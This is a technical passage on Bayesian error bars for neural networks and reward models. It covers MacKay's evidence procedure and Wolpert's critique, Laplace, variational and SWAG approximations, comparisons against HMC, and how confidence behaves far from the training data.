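The term log p(D | ŵ) measures how well ŵ fits the data. The remaining terms are the logarithm of what MacKay calls the Occam factor. With a single weight and data curvature h, the last two combine into the logarithm of √(λ/(h + λ)), which is the ratio of the posterior standard deviation to the prior standard deviation. A wide prior spreads its probability over many values of the weight. If the data rule out most of them, the ratio is small and the evidence falls.

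For the reward model with one weight and ten comparisons, the formula gives these values, up to rounding:

| λ | ŵ | log-likelihood at ŵ | log Occam factor | log evidence | posterior s.d. of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.307 | −5.01 | −1.52 | −6.53 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.897 | −5.21 | −0.96 | −6.18 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.240 | −6.28 | −0.40 | −6.68 | 0.28 |

The fit is best at λ = 0.1, but the Occam factor lowers the evidence by more than the better fit raises it. At λ = 10, the prior keeps the weight so close to zero that the model cannot fit eight wins in ten.

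The differences are small, though, and ten comparisons are too few to determine λ. The data are only 1.4 times as probable at λ = 1 as at λ = 0.1, and 1.7 times as probable as at λ = 10. Even with an infinite λ, where the model gives each outcome a probability of one half, the log evidence is −6.93, so the data are still about half as probable as at λ = 1.

### How many weights the data determine

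Setting the derivative of the log evidence to zero gives a rule for finding the best λ without a search. Let h₁, …, h_k be the eigenvalues of C. Each measures how tightly the data constrain one direction in weight space, and log det(C + λI) is the sum of log(hᵢ + λ). The weights ŵ also change with λ, but they already maximise log p(D | ŵ) − (λ/2)‖ŵ‖², so a small change in them has no first-order effect on that sum. If we also treat the hᵢ as fixed, the condition is

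−½‖ŵ‖² + k/(2λ) − ½ Σ 1/(hᵢ + λ) = 0

Multiplying by 2λ and rearranging gives

λ‖ŵ‖² = k − Σ λ/(hᵢ + λ) = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ) = γ

Each term of γ lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 where the data constrain a direction much more tightly than the prior does, and close to 0 where the prior does nearly all the work. So γ is the effective number of well-determined weights, and the update is

λ = γ/‖ŵ‖²

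This is the usual way to estimate a variance: the prior variance 1/λ is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of weights that the data determine. Dividing by k instead would also count the undetermined weights, which are near zero only because of the prior.

In the example at λ = 1, h is 2.06, so γ = 2.06/3.06 = 0.67. Dividing by ŵ² = 0.80 gives a new λ of about 0.84. After repeated refits of the weight and updates of λ, λ settles at about 0.76 and the posterior standard deviation at 0.60. The evidence formula peaks at a slightly lower λ, near 0.64, because the update ignores how h changes with ŵ. Using 0.76 instead lowers the log evidence by less than 0.01. Li, Mao and colleagues remark that the procedure was long mainly a heuristic, and relate it to the EM algorithm, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables.

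Computing every eigenvalue is impractical for a large network, but γ also equals Σ sᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the variance of the predicted reward difference for training comparison i and sᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) as before. In the example, each of the ten comparisons contributes 0.206 × 0.327 ≈ 0.067, so the total is again 0.67. This formula needs only the error bars on the training data, which posterior samples like those Antorán Cabiscol drew for ResNet-50 can provide.

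### What λ controls

In the earlier example, the reward has one weight for length and one for facts, and length and facts always rose together in training. The data curvature has eigenvalues 200 and 0, so γ is almost exactly 1. If a response has one more unit of both length and facts than its rival, the standard deviation of the difference in reward is 0.100 at λ = 0.1 and 0.098 at λ = 10. If the response is merely padded, with one more unit of length and no more facts, the standard deviation is 2.24 at λ = 0.1, 0.71 at λ = 1 and 0.23 at λ = 10. Raising λ a hundredfold therefore reduces the standard deviation about tenfold for a padded response, while barely changing it for a response like those in the training data.

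The evidence sets λ here from the size of w₁ + w₂, the only combination that the data constrain. The same λ then sets the uncertainty about w₁ − w₂, on which there are no data. This is sound if both combinations come from the same Gaussian, as a prior with a single λ assumes. The evidence cannot be used to test that assumption in this case, because adding a direction with hᵢ = 0 does not change the evidence. Its two ½ log λ terms cancel, and its fitted weight is zero. In a reward model, the directions that separate padded responses from good ones may well have hᵢ = 0.

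### What MacKay tested

In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay fitted a curve to noisy points as a weighted sum of 60 bump-shaped functions. With λ = 6,000 the curve was too smooth to follow the data, and with a tiny λ it followed the noise. The evidence peaked at λ = 2.5, with a one-standard-deviation interval from 1.3 to 5.0. He also measured the error on two test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set, but the λ that minimised this error was much less clear.

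The error bars on the curve widened where the points were sparse, but not near one point that lay well off the curve. This model assigns low probability to sudden jumps, so it treats such a point as an outlier. MacKay states that such error bars assume the model is correct.

MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, reports a good correlation between the evidence and generalisation for neural network models "well matched to a problem". He did not find the correlation at first. He took this as a sign of a poor assumption in the model, and the correlation appeared after he changed the model.

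These tests did not convince David Wolpert. In *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks* (1993), he points out that the test error in the interpolation problem hardly changes as λ varies over three orders of magnitude around 2.5, so almost any method of choosing λ would have passed. He also objects that MacKay revised the network model while looking at the test set, and says he should have used separate validation data. Both criticisms seem fair. The flat test error is also weak support for the error bars, because it measures only the fitted curve, and λ can change the error bars a great deal while barely changing the curve.

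### Wolpert's case for integrating λ out

Wolpert's main objection is that the approximation is unnecessary. One can average the prior over λ before any data arrive. If every positive λ has equal weight, as he takes MacKay to assume, the integral has a closed form:

p(w) ∝ ∫ λ^(k/2) exp(−λ‖w‖²/2) dλ ∝ ‖w‖^−(k+2)

This needs no iteration and holds for every dataset. In Wolpert's view, it also shows that the exact prior p(w) does not depend on the data, and that the evidence procedure supplies only "a data-dependent approximation to a data-independent quantity". He proves that no average over a spread of λ values can equal a Gaussian prior with a single λ.

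The averaged prior is infinite at w = 0, so if the noise level is known, the most probable weights under the exact posterior are all zero, whatever the data. Wolpert calls this answer silly and blames the flat prior over λ. But it is exact under the stated assumptions, so he concludes that the evidence procedure's estimate of the weights is entirely approximation error. Capping λ at a large value moves the peak only slightly away from zero.

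MacKay replied in *Hyperparameters*, later published in a journal as *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters* (1999), that the peak is the wrong thing to look for. In many dimensions, very little probability lies near the point of highest density. For a Gaussian with unit variance in 1,000 dimensions, 90 per cent of the probability is in a shell of radius 31.6 and thickness 2.8, although the density is about 10²¹⁷ times higher at the centre than in the shell.

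MacKay compares maximising the evidence with integrating out λ in an example with four widgets. An instrument measures a property of each widget with noise of standard deviation 1, giving readings of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. Maximising the evidence gives λ = 0.124 and estimates of about ±2.8 and ±2.5, each with an error of 0.9. Integrating out λ and then fitting a Gaussian at the peak gives almost the same answer. MacKay then adds four unmeasured widgets. Under the evidence procedure, the estimates for the measured widgets stay the same, as they should, because each unmeasured widget adds zero to γ. When λ is integrated out, its effective value rises to 79, and the estimates for the measured widgets shrink to about ±0.04, with errors of 0.11.

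A large network resembles the second case, since most of its directions are undetermined. MacKay advises integrating over the weights, because there are many of them, and maximising over the few settings such as λ. He adds that this works only if the data determine several weights, because the standard deviation of log λ is about √(2/γ). He thinks γ ≈ 3 is often enough. In the one-weight example γ is about 0.7, so λ is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, and the error bar in an undetermined direction is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

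MacKay's reply is convincing about where to centre the Gaussian, but Wolpert's point about the prior still holds, because the data only determine the width within a family of Gaussians that somebody chose beforehand. In the widget example, the evidence procedure gives each unmeasured widget an error of 1/√0.124, or 2.8, using only the measured ones. It would still give 2.8 if the unmeasured widgets came from a factory whose products vary ten times as much.

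When γ is too small to justify using a single best λ, MacKay suggests keeping λ as an explicit variable and integrating it out last. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026) develops the same idea for a wide class of statistical models. It uses a Laplace approximation to integrate out the many latent parameters, then samples the few that remain.

### Networks that are not at a minimum

The evidence formula contains ‖ŵ‖², so evaluating it correctly requires the right weights as well as the right curvature. MacKay's original procedure retrained the network after each update of λ. Retraining a modern network takes too much compute, so people typically update λ using the weights they already have, which are seldom at a minimum even for the original λ.

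If training in the one-weight example had stopped halfway, at w = 0.45, the update from λ = 1 would have given 3.5 instead of 0.84, and error bars in undetermined directions would be half as wide. Error bars can also come out too wide. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) shows a network of 2,600 weights on toy data where the standard formula gives error bars wider than the spread of the outcomes. This is probably because weights that the data do not constrain stay near their random starting values, where they add to ‖ŵ‖² without adding to γ.

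Their correction uses the fact that the linearised network has a well-defined minimum even when the real network is not at one. They fit a linear model on the trained network's gradients g(x) until it converges, which is a convex problem. They then put the linear model's weights into ‖ŵ‖², update λ, and repeat. The trained network still makes the predictions, and the linear model's weights only set λ and hence the error bars. They compute the curvature once, because recomputing it at each step made no difference in their experiments.

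Normalisation layers cause a further problem because they rescale their inputs to a standard size. Multiplying the weights that feed into one by any positive constant therefore leaves the output unchanged. A smaller constant always reduces the weight-decay penalty, and there is no smallest positive constant, so the loss has no minimum. Training therefore leaves these weights at an arbitrary scale, which affects the error bars. Antorán and colleagues prove that a separate λ for each group of normalised weights removes this dependence, provided one also uses their linear-model fit. If a group's weights double, its gradients halve and its best λ falls to a quarter, and these changes cancel in the predictive variance. They report that the two corrections together clearly outperformed the standard procedure on a range of architectures, including transformers. A drawback of separate λ values is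 that, by MacKay's condition, the data must determine a few weights in every group.

Networks without normalisation layers have a similar problem, which *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses. Take the two-weight network w₁ · ReLU(w₂x) from the previous section, with unit curvature from the data. By the paper's formula, the best λ is 0.41 if training ended at (1, 1) and 0.22 if it ended at (2, 0.5), although the two networks compute the same function. The variance of the output at x = 1 is then 0.83 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, so choosing λ by the evidence does not remove the discrepancy that a fixed λ produced. The paper proposes first rescaling each hidden unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have a fixed ratio, which can also be chosen by the evidence. Networks that differ only by such rescaling then get the same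 λ and the same error bars. The paper reports better uncertainty estimates than the standard method, but its proofs cover only this consistency across rescalings.

Most recent work repairs or reuses the 1992 formula. In their *laplax* paper, Weber and colleagues still describe maximising the marginal likelihood as a common way to select settings. The calculation is easy for a last-layer posterior on a large reward model, because C has only a few thousand eigenvalues. For millions of adapter weights, Kronecker factors make the determinant feasible to compute, but the result is the evidence for the cruder Kronecker-factored approximation.

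### Validation data and outliers

The usual alternative is to choose λ by the loss on held-out validation data. MacKay lists four advantages of the evidence over validation loss: it leaves all the data for training, it can be optimised during training, it is free of the sampling noise in a validation score, and it has a gradient, so many settings can be tuned at once. Validation, however, measures predictions directly, without assuming that the posterior is Gaussian or that training reached a minimum. Wolpert adds that anyone who judges the evidence by its correlation with held-out error already trusts held-out error and might as well use that error to set λ.

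The two methods are closer than they look. By the chain rule of probability,

log p(D | λ) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, earlier comparisons, λ)

The evidence is therefore a running validation score, in which the model predicts each outcome from the ones before it. The example's log evidence of −6.18 over ten comparisons corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.54 per outcome, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip. Every input in the sum comes from the training set, and validation inputs normally come from the same source. In the length-and-facts example, length and facts would also rise together in held-out comparisons, and any λ from 0.1 to 10 would predict the outcomes about equally well. Neither score shows how wide the error bar on a padded response should be.

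One could instead collect responses unlike the training data and choose a λ that gives them wide error bars while keeping those on ordinary responses narrow. Such responses do provide information about the directions that the training data leave undetermined. Suppose annotators examined padded responses and found that the predicted differences in reward were typically wrong by 2. Setting λ = 1/8 would give these differences a standard deviation of 2 and hardly change the error bars on ordinary responses.

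But if developers have labels for the outliers, it is usually better to train on them. Forty comparisons in which only length differs would reduce the standard deviation for a padded response from 0.71 to about 0.3 at best, and would also correct the predicted reward. Without labels, a developer can choose wide error bars but can't measure how wide they should be, and placing a prior on the network's outputs instead of its weights would be a more direct way to make that choice. A single λ also widens the error bars in every undetermined direction at once, so a λ tuned on random strings of words will be right for fluent padding only if the same prior variance suits both.

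## Other Gaussian approximations and what one Gaussian leaves out

The Laplace approximation takes the width of its Gaussian from the curvature at a single point. Variational inference instead searches for the Gaussian closest to the posterior, and SWAG (stochastic weight averaging, Gaussian) computes a mean and covariance from the weights the optimiser visits.

### The closest Gaussian

Let q(w) be a Gaussian with an adjustable mean and covariance. Variational inference chooses them to minimise KL(q ‖ posterior), the average over q of log q(w) − log p(w | D). Bayes' rule turns this into

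KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q[−log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior) + log p(D)

where E_q is an average over weights drawn from q. The last term does not depend on q, so one minimises the first two, which are the average training loss and a cost for moving away from the prior. A KL divergence is never negative, so minus the sum of those two terms is a lower bound on the log evidence.

For the best variational Gaussian q, the gradient of the negative log posterior averages to zero over q, and the average Hessian over q equals the inverse covariance. Laplace's method applies the same two conditions only at the posterior's peak. For the reward model with one weight and ten comparisons, the variational Gaussian is about 0.94 ± 0.58, compared with 0.90 ± 0.57 for Laplace and 0.94 ± 0.59 for the exact posterior. The curvature at the peak does not reflect the posterior's longer tail, but averaging over q moves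 the mean towards it.

The variational Gaussian q tends to be too narrow when the posterior has a less convenient shape. The divergence is an average over q, so it is large if q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but rises only a little if q misses a region of high posterior probability. Suppose the posterior has two equal peaks at −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A Gaussian that covers only one peak has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, while one with the posterior's mean and standard deviation, 0 and 4.1, has a divergence of 2.1. Minimising the divergence therefore fits q to one peak and understates the standard deviation fourfold.

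Correlated weights cause the same problem if q has a diagonal covariance, a restriction known as mean-field. When the posterior is Gaussian with inverse covariance H, the best diagonal q gives weight i a variance of 1/Hᵢᵢ. This is the diagonal Laplace approximation, which made the error bar on a padded response far too narrow in the length-and-facts example.

### From Bayes by Backprop to IVON

Hinton and van Camp introduced the diagonal version for neural networks in 1993, and Barber and Bishop extended it to full covariances later in the decade. A full covariance is too large for modern networks, so most later work went back to the diagonal version. In Bayes by Backprop (2015), Blundell and colleagues store a mean m and a standard deviation σ for every weight. At each step they draw weights m + σz, with z from a standard normal distribution, compute the loss at those weights, and adjust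 m and σ by ordinary gradient descent.

Bayes by Backprop did not scale well. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, list several explanations that people have offered, including noisy gradients and poor priors. Their own optimiser, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), follows the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution q. IVON draws weights w from q, computes the gradient ĝ of the average loss there, and estimates the curvature of each weight as

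ĥ = ĝ · (w − m)/σ²

To see why this works, suppose the loss is quadratic with curvature h. The gradient is then h(w − m) plus a constant, and its product with (w − m)/σ² averages to h. IVON keeps running averages g and h of these estimates and updates

m ← m − α(g + δm)/(h + δ),  σ² = 1/(N(h + δ))

Here α is the learning rate, δ the weight decay and N the number of training examples. An extra term in the update for h keeps it positive, since individual curvature estimates can be negative. Nδ is the prior precision λ, so the variance is 1/(Nh + λ), as in the diagonal Laplace approximation but with the curvature averaged over q. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) shows that the algorithm corresponds line by line to Adam, the standard optimiser. However, Adam squares the gradient where IVON estimates the curvature, and takes a square root that IVON omits.

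This makes IVON's computational demands almost as low as Adam's. Shen and colleagues used IVON to train a 773-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch and reached a validation perplexity of 12.6 (lower is better), compared with 13.0 for AdamW, the usual variant of Adam. They tuned IVON by a grid search on a smaller model but took AdamW's settings from earlier work, so part of the gap may come from tuning. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, IVON had a lower negative log-likelihood (0.219) than Bayes by Backprop (0.289) and last-layer Laplace (0.284). However, they fixed λ at 10 for Laplace instead of choosing it by the evidence.

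*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) applied IVON to the adapters of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and averaged the results over six commonsense question sets. BLoB is an earlier adapter method based on Bayes by Backprop.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, no posterior | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
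| Laplace-LoRA, Kronecker factors | 79.2 | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| BLoB | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON-LoRA | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |

IVON was the most accurate, but both older Bayesian methods had better calibration and likelihood. Laplace-LoRA still looks like the better choice here for anyone who cares more about good uncertainty estimates than accuracy.

Two of IVON's usual settings also narrow its Gaussian. Cong and colleagues set the 10 per cent of adapter weights with the largest posterior variance to zero after training, and leave them out when they sample models. This improves calibration on ordinary questions, but it removes the weights that the data constrain least. The second setting is N, which many users raise far above the size of the dataset to stabilise training. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) reports that a value of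 10⁹ is common. For UltraFeedback, which has 62,000 comparisons, this value would make every error bar about 127 times too narrow.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues use the Gaussian for exploration, where its exact width matters less. During reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers, they draw four sets of weights from the policy's posterior and generate four of the 16 responses to each prompt with each set. Average scores for two 7-billion-parameter models rose from 43.0 to 44.0 and from 45.4 to 46.9. Weight noise can change which token is most likely, while a higher sampling temperature only flattens the probabilities and keeps their order. Another successor, *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026), applies IVON to audio models.

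### A Gaussian from the optimiser's path

SWAG, which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, fits a Gaussian to the weights the optimiser visits near the end of training, so it needs neither a new objective nor a Hessian. A constant learning rate keeps the optimiser moving around the minimum. The average of the visited weights becomes the Gaussian's mean, and their scatter gives a covariance with a diagonal part and a low-rank part. In Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, which used 40 epochs at the constant learning rate and a rank of 20, SWAG had a negative log-likelihood of 0.230, slightly worse than IVON and clearly better than last-layer Laplace.

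The scatter of SWAG's iterates depends on the learning rate and batch size, neither of which appears in the posterior. A more serious problem for conservative optimisation is that the iterates fluctuate only in directions where the data produce gradients. In the length-and-facts example, every gradient from the comparisons points along (1, 1), so the difference w₁ − w₂ does not fluctuate, and weight decay only shrinks it. SWAG's Gaussian is therefore narrow in the direction where the posterior is widest, and it gives a padded response a small error bar.

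### Separate modes and curved valleys

Even the best single Gaussian has only one peak, while a network's posterior usually has many. Some of these peaks are harmless copies of each other, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. A layer of 1,000 units therefore has 1,000! equivalent arrangements.

Other peaks in the posterior correspond to different functions. Suppose one training run produces a reward model that adds 2 for each unit of length and ignores facts, while another produces one that adds 2 for each fact and ignores length. If length and facts always rise together in the comparisons, both models fit equally well. For a response with one extra unit of length and no extra facts, the first predicts a gain of 2 and the second a gain of 0. Averaging the two with equal weight gives 1 ± 1, but a Gaussian around the first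 might give 2 ± 0.1. Separate peaks like these can arise from the earlier layers, which a last-layer approximation treats as known, but not within a linear head, whose posterior has a single peak.

The obvious remedy is to train several networks and put a Gaussian around each. Shen and colleagues did this with five IVON runs, and the negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.219 to 0.179, compared with 0.198 for an ordinary ensemble of five networks. However, the mixture's calibration error rose from 0.8 to 2.9 per cent.

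A single Gaussian fits a curved valley of good weights poorly, even when the posterior has only one peak. In the earlier network w₁ · ReLU(w₂x), a straight step of length 1 from (1, 1) halved the slope, while a step of the same length along the curve ends near (1.87, 0.53), where the slope is still 1.

### Where the Hessian is singular

In some places the valley has no single direction. Take f(x) = w₁w₂x with λ = 1, and suppose that 10,000 measurements at x = 1, with noise of standard deviation 1, average exactly zero. The weights that fit the data well form a cross, since either w₁ or w₂ can be anything if the other is zero. The MAP estimate is the centre of the cross, where the data's Hessian is entirely zero. This is not unusual, because weight decay shrinks the incoming and outgoing weights of an unneeded hidden unit to zero together, which leaves the unit at the centre of such a cross.

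Where both weights are zero, the prior supplies all the curvature, so the Laplace approximation is a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight. Sampling weights from it gives the output at x = 1 a standard deviation of 1. Linearised prediction gives 0, because the gradient of w₁w₂ vanishes at that point. Exact integration gives 0.009. At x = 100, the exact standard deviation is 0.9, which is no longer negligible, but linearised prediction still gives 0.

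A single Gaussian also gives the wrong evidence. In an ordinary model with k weights and n data points, the log evidence is about (k/2) log n below the best log-likelihood when n is large. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces k/2 with a learning coefficient, which is smaller when many weight settings fit equally well, and adds a log log n term. The coefficient depends on the shape of the whole set of good weights, not only on the curvature at one of them. Wei, Murfet and colleagues argue in *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good* that neural networks are singular in this sense, so Laplace's method is inappropriate for them.

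For the cross, k/2 is 1 but the learning coefficient is ½. Relative to the best log-likelihood, the exact log evidence is −3.2. Subtracting ½ log n for each weight gives −9.2, and the Laplace formula gives 0 because the curvature it uses is zero.

Adding a prior term makes the matrix invertible, so the Gaussian has a finite width and the evidence formula gives a number. That number is still wrong, and the Gaussian is still round although the posterior is cross-shaped. The Laplace evidence also cannot be used to choose λ, because it is the same for every λ, whereas exact integration shows that the measurements are 5.7 times as probable at λ = 10 as at λ = 1.

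### Comparison with long sampling runs

Measuring how much these defects matter in a real network requires a close approximation to the true posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) obtained one with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* HMC treats the negative log posterior as a landscape, gives a particle at the current weights a random push, and simulates its motion. An accept-or-reject step then corrects for simulation errors. Given enough time, the particle's stopping points are samples from the exact posterior, whatever its shape.

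The main experiment used a small image classifier, ResNet-20, and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Izmailov and colleagues removed batch normalisation and random image augmentation because neither gives a well-defined likelihood. Each sample took 70,248 steps, each requiring a gradient over the whole training set. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. This took as much computation as over 60 million epochs of ordinary training, and they ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They present the result as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and do not recommend HMC for practical use.

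Nobody can prove that such chains have converged. The standard diagnostic compares the variation between chains with the variation within each, and a ratio near 1 is consistent with convergence. The ratio was below 1.1 for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities, but some individual weights had very large ratios. So the chains mostly agreed about predictions without having explored the same weights.

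The table compares each method's predictions with those of HMC on the test images. Agreement is the share of images on which both choose the same class. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between their class probabilities, averaged over images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, so it shows roughly the best score a method could get.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Total variation |
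|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 |

The last two methods add noise to ordinary gradient steps so that the weights move through the posterior. They need less compute than HMC but still a lot, as the Langevin run took 10,000 epochs. On agreement with HMC, mean-field variational inference closed less than half of the gap between one ordinary network and HMC compared with itself. The ensemble did better, although many people regard ensembles as non-Bayesian. The comparison does not include a Laplace approximation and covers only images like the training data. On corrupted images, HMC was less accurate than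 the ensemble.

A NeurIPS 2021 competition also scored entries by how closely their predictions matched those of HMC. Shen and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 a mixture of Gaussians from several runs of an early version of IVON came first, with 78.7 per cent agreement. A mixture of SWAG Gaussians reached 77.8 per cent and a form of ensemble 77.3 per cent. The method used to fit each Gaussian seems to have made little difference once the mixture covered several peaks.

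The HMC runs also suggest that modes and valleys are not always distinct. In a flat slice through three samples from one chain, each sample appeared to sit on an isolated peak, even though the chain had moved between them. With the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. Much of the variety in predictions therefore seems to lie in connected, curved regions, which would explain the appeal of methods that bend a Gaussian rather than add more Gaussians.

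### Bending the Gaussian

Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, keep the Laplace covariance but use each draw as an initial velocity. Starting at the MAP estimate, the weights then move along a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line on a curved surface. The surface here is the graph of the loss L over weight space, on which a small step v has squared length

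‖v‖² + (∇L · v)²

Steps that change the loss count as longer, so the path bends to stay where the loss is low. Computing the path requires solving a differential equation for every sample, and each solver step needs a gradient and a Hessian-vector product over the data.

On a toy classification task, the Riemannian version reduced the negative log-likelihood from 0.325 with linearised Laplace to 0.287. It was also less sensitive to λ. Without tuning of λ, the linearised version worsened to 0.403 while the Riemannian one stayed at 0.285. The Riemannian version also had the better likelihood on all six small tabular datasets. On handwritten digits (MNIST), its negative log-likelihood was 0.115, against 0.204 for the linearised version, but its calibration error of 2.5 per cent was worse than the 1.1 per cent of the network with no posterior.

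These networks were small because the number of solver steps grows with the number of weights. Bergamin and colleagues also note that the method works less well when the Hessian is extremely degenerate, because the initial velocities become huge. Large reward models with far more weights than comparisons are likely to have this problem.

*Walking on the Fiber* (Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic, 2025) introduces MetricBNN, a method that avoids the Hessian. A fibre here is a connected set of weights that fit about equally well. MetricBNN starts several copies of the trained network and gives each a random direction. Each copy repeatedly takes a small step in its direction, then a few gradient steps to bring the loss back down. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, then learns coordinates in which these winding paths become straight. MetricBNN draws a new network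 by picking a path at random, picking a point uniformly along it, and decoding that point into weights.

MetricBNN had a negative log-likelihood of 0.12 on MNIST, compared with 0.17 for an ensemble, but the ensemble did better on pictures of clothing, with 0.47 against 0.58. On one of the six tabular datasets, MetricBNN's calibration error was 27 per cent, the worst of the eleven methods tested. In the same experiments, the Riemannian method's negative log-likelihood on MNIST was 1.11, almost ten times the figure in its original paper. Reichlin and colleagues attribute such differences to the size of the network and how it reached its MAP estimate. If so, neither set of results is much help in predicting how the methods would perform on another network.

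The width of MetricBNN's distribution also depends mainly on the step size and the number of steps. In the toy regression task, each copy took 100 steps of length 0.1, so it could drift up to 10 units in a direction that does not affect the loss. Twice as many steps would let it drift about twice as far, even with the same data and prior.

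## What the error bars do far from the training data

Whether error bars widen away from the training data depends on the architecture, the prior and the kind of distance involved. People usually justify using a weight posterior by arguing that the error bars do widen, because plausible networks agree where there are data and disagree elsewhere. Theorists have most closely studied the effect of multiplying an input by ever larger numbers.

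### Confidence along a ray

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and in each region its output is a linear function plus a constant. As an input x is scaled by a growing factor δ, the point δx eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, the gap between the highest class score and the others grows linearly with δ, so the probability of the top class tends to 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for almost every starting input. They assume only that no two classes have the same linear part in any region, which is very likely to hold in a normally trained network.

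Temperature scaling does not fix this overconfidence, because the gap between the scores still grows without limit after they are all divided by a constant. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not fix it either, because inputs far from the data get high confidence. The overconfidence comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that a network of Gaussian bumps centred on the training points gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data, because every bump is close to zero there.

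The theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For images, Hein and colleagues proposed a training method that adds noise images to each batch, searches near each one for the input on which the network is most confident, and penalises that confidence.

### What a Gaussian on the weights changes

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian over the weights keeps the limit below 1. They use the approximation introduced earlier, sigmoid(m/√(1 + πv/8)), where m and v are the mean and variance of the output. Along the ray, m and √v both grow in proportion to δ, so their ratio settles at a constant. With a Gaussian on the last layer only, the limiting confidence is at most

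sigmoid(‖ŵ‖ / √(πs/8))

where s is the posterior variance in the most tightly determined direction. A similar bound holds with a Gaussian on all the weights.

In the one-weight reward model, the weight is 0.897 with a standard deviation of 0.572. If one response cites ten more sources than its rival, the trained weight alone gives it a 0.9999 probability of being better, while the approximation gives 0.918. As the gap in sources grows, the approximation's probability approaches a limit of 0.924.

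The proofs cover only binary classification and depend on the approximate formula, but in this example the limit can be worked out exactly. As z grows, sigmoid(wz) tends to 1 if w is positive and to 0 if it is negative, so its average tends to the probability that w is positive, which is 0.942 under the Gaussian and 0.951 under the exact posterior. Even with exact inference, the model would therefore predict a probability of about 0.95 for a response with a million extra citations. The remaining uncertainty is only about whether citations help or hurt. The posterior includes no uncertainty about whether each citation counts as much as the last, because every value of the weight implies that it does.

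The predicted reward difference is 0.897z with a standard deviation of 0.572z. The error bar widens without limit, but the mean stays 1.57 standard deviations above zero at every distance, so the predicted probability that the difference is positive never falls towards one half. Subtracting one standard deviation from the reward would still leave it rising with z.

More data of the same kind shrink the error bar on the far-away prediction. If the better-sourced response wins 80 per cent of 10,000 comparisons, the weight is about 1.39 ± 0.025. The predicted difference for a response with 1,000 extra citations is about 1,385 ± 25, although no two responses in the comparisons differed by more than one citation.

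With several features, the bound can also be too loose to be useful. If both trained weights are 1 in the length-and-facts example, the posterior variance in the tightest direction is 1/201, so the bound is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁴. The actual limit as padding increases is about 0.90, because the data leave the padding direction undetermined.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the theory on uniform noise images multiplied by 100, using four tasks with two classes each. The ordinary networks had a mean confidence of 99 to 100 per cent, and temperature scaling barely changed this. Last-layer Laplace reduced it to between 51 and 68 per cent, where 50 means complete ignorance. But they had chosen the prior variance partly to give low confidence on unscaled noise images, so low confidence on scaled ones is less surprising. Last-layer Laplace also lowered mean confidence on ordinary test images, from 99.9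 to 79.4 per cent on pairs of digits and from 96.3 to 76.4 per cent on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy stayed the same, as it must with this approximation, so the new confidence was probably much too low.

Results with more than two classes were less consistent. On noise multiplied by 2,000, last-layer Laplace gave a mean confidence of 17 per cent for a CIFAR-10 network, close to the ideal of 10 per cent for ten classes. For the MNIST network it gave 99.9 per cent, practically the same as without a posterior. A Kronecker-factored Gaussian on all the weights gave 62 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 56 per cent for MNIST. The paper concludes that all the Bayesian methods perform well far from the data, but the last-layer result on MNIST contradicts this.

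### Variance that grows faster than distance

Confidence falls all the way to one half only if the standard deviation grows faster than the mean. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) achieve this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* by adding infinitely many ReLU features to the trained network.

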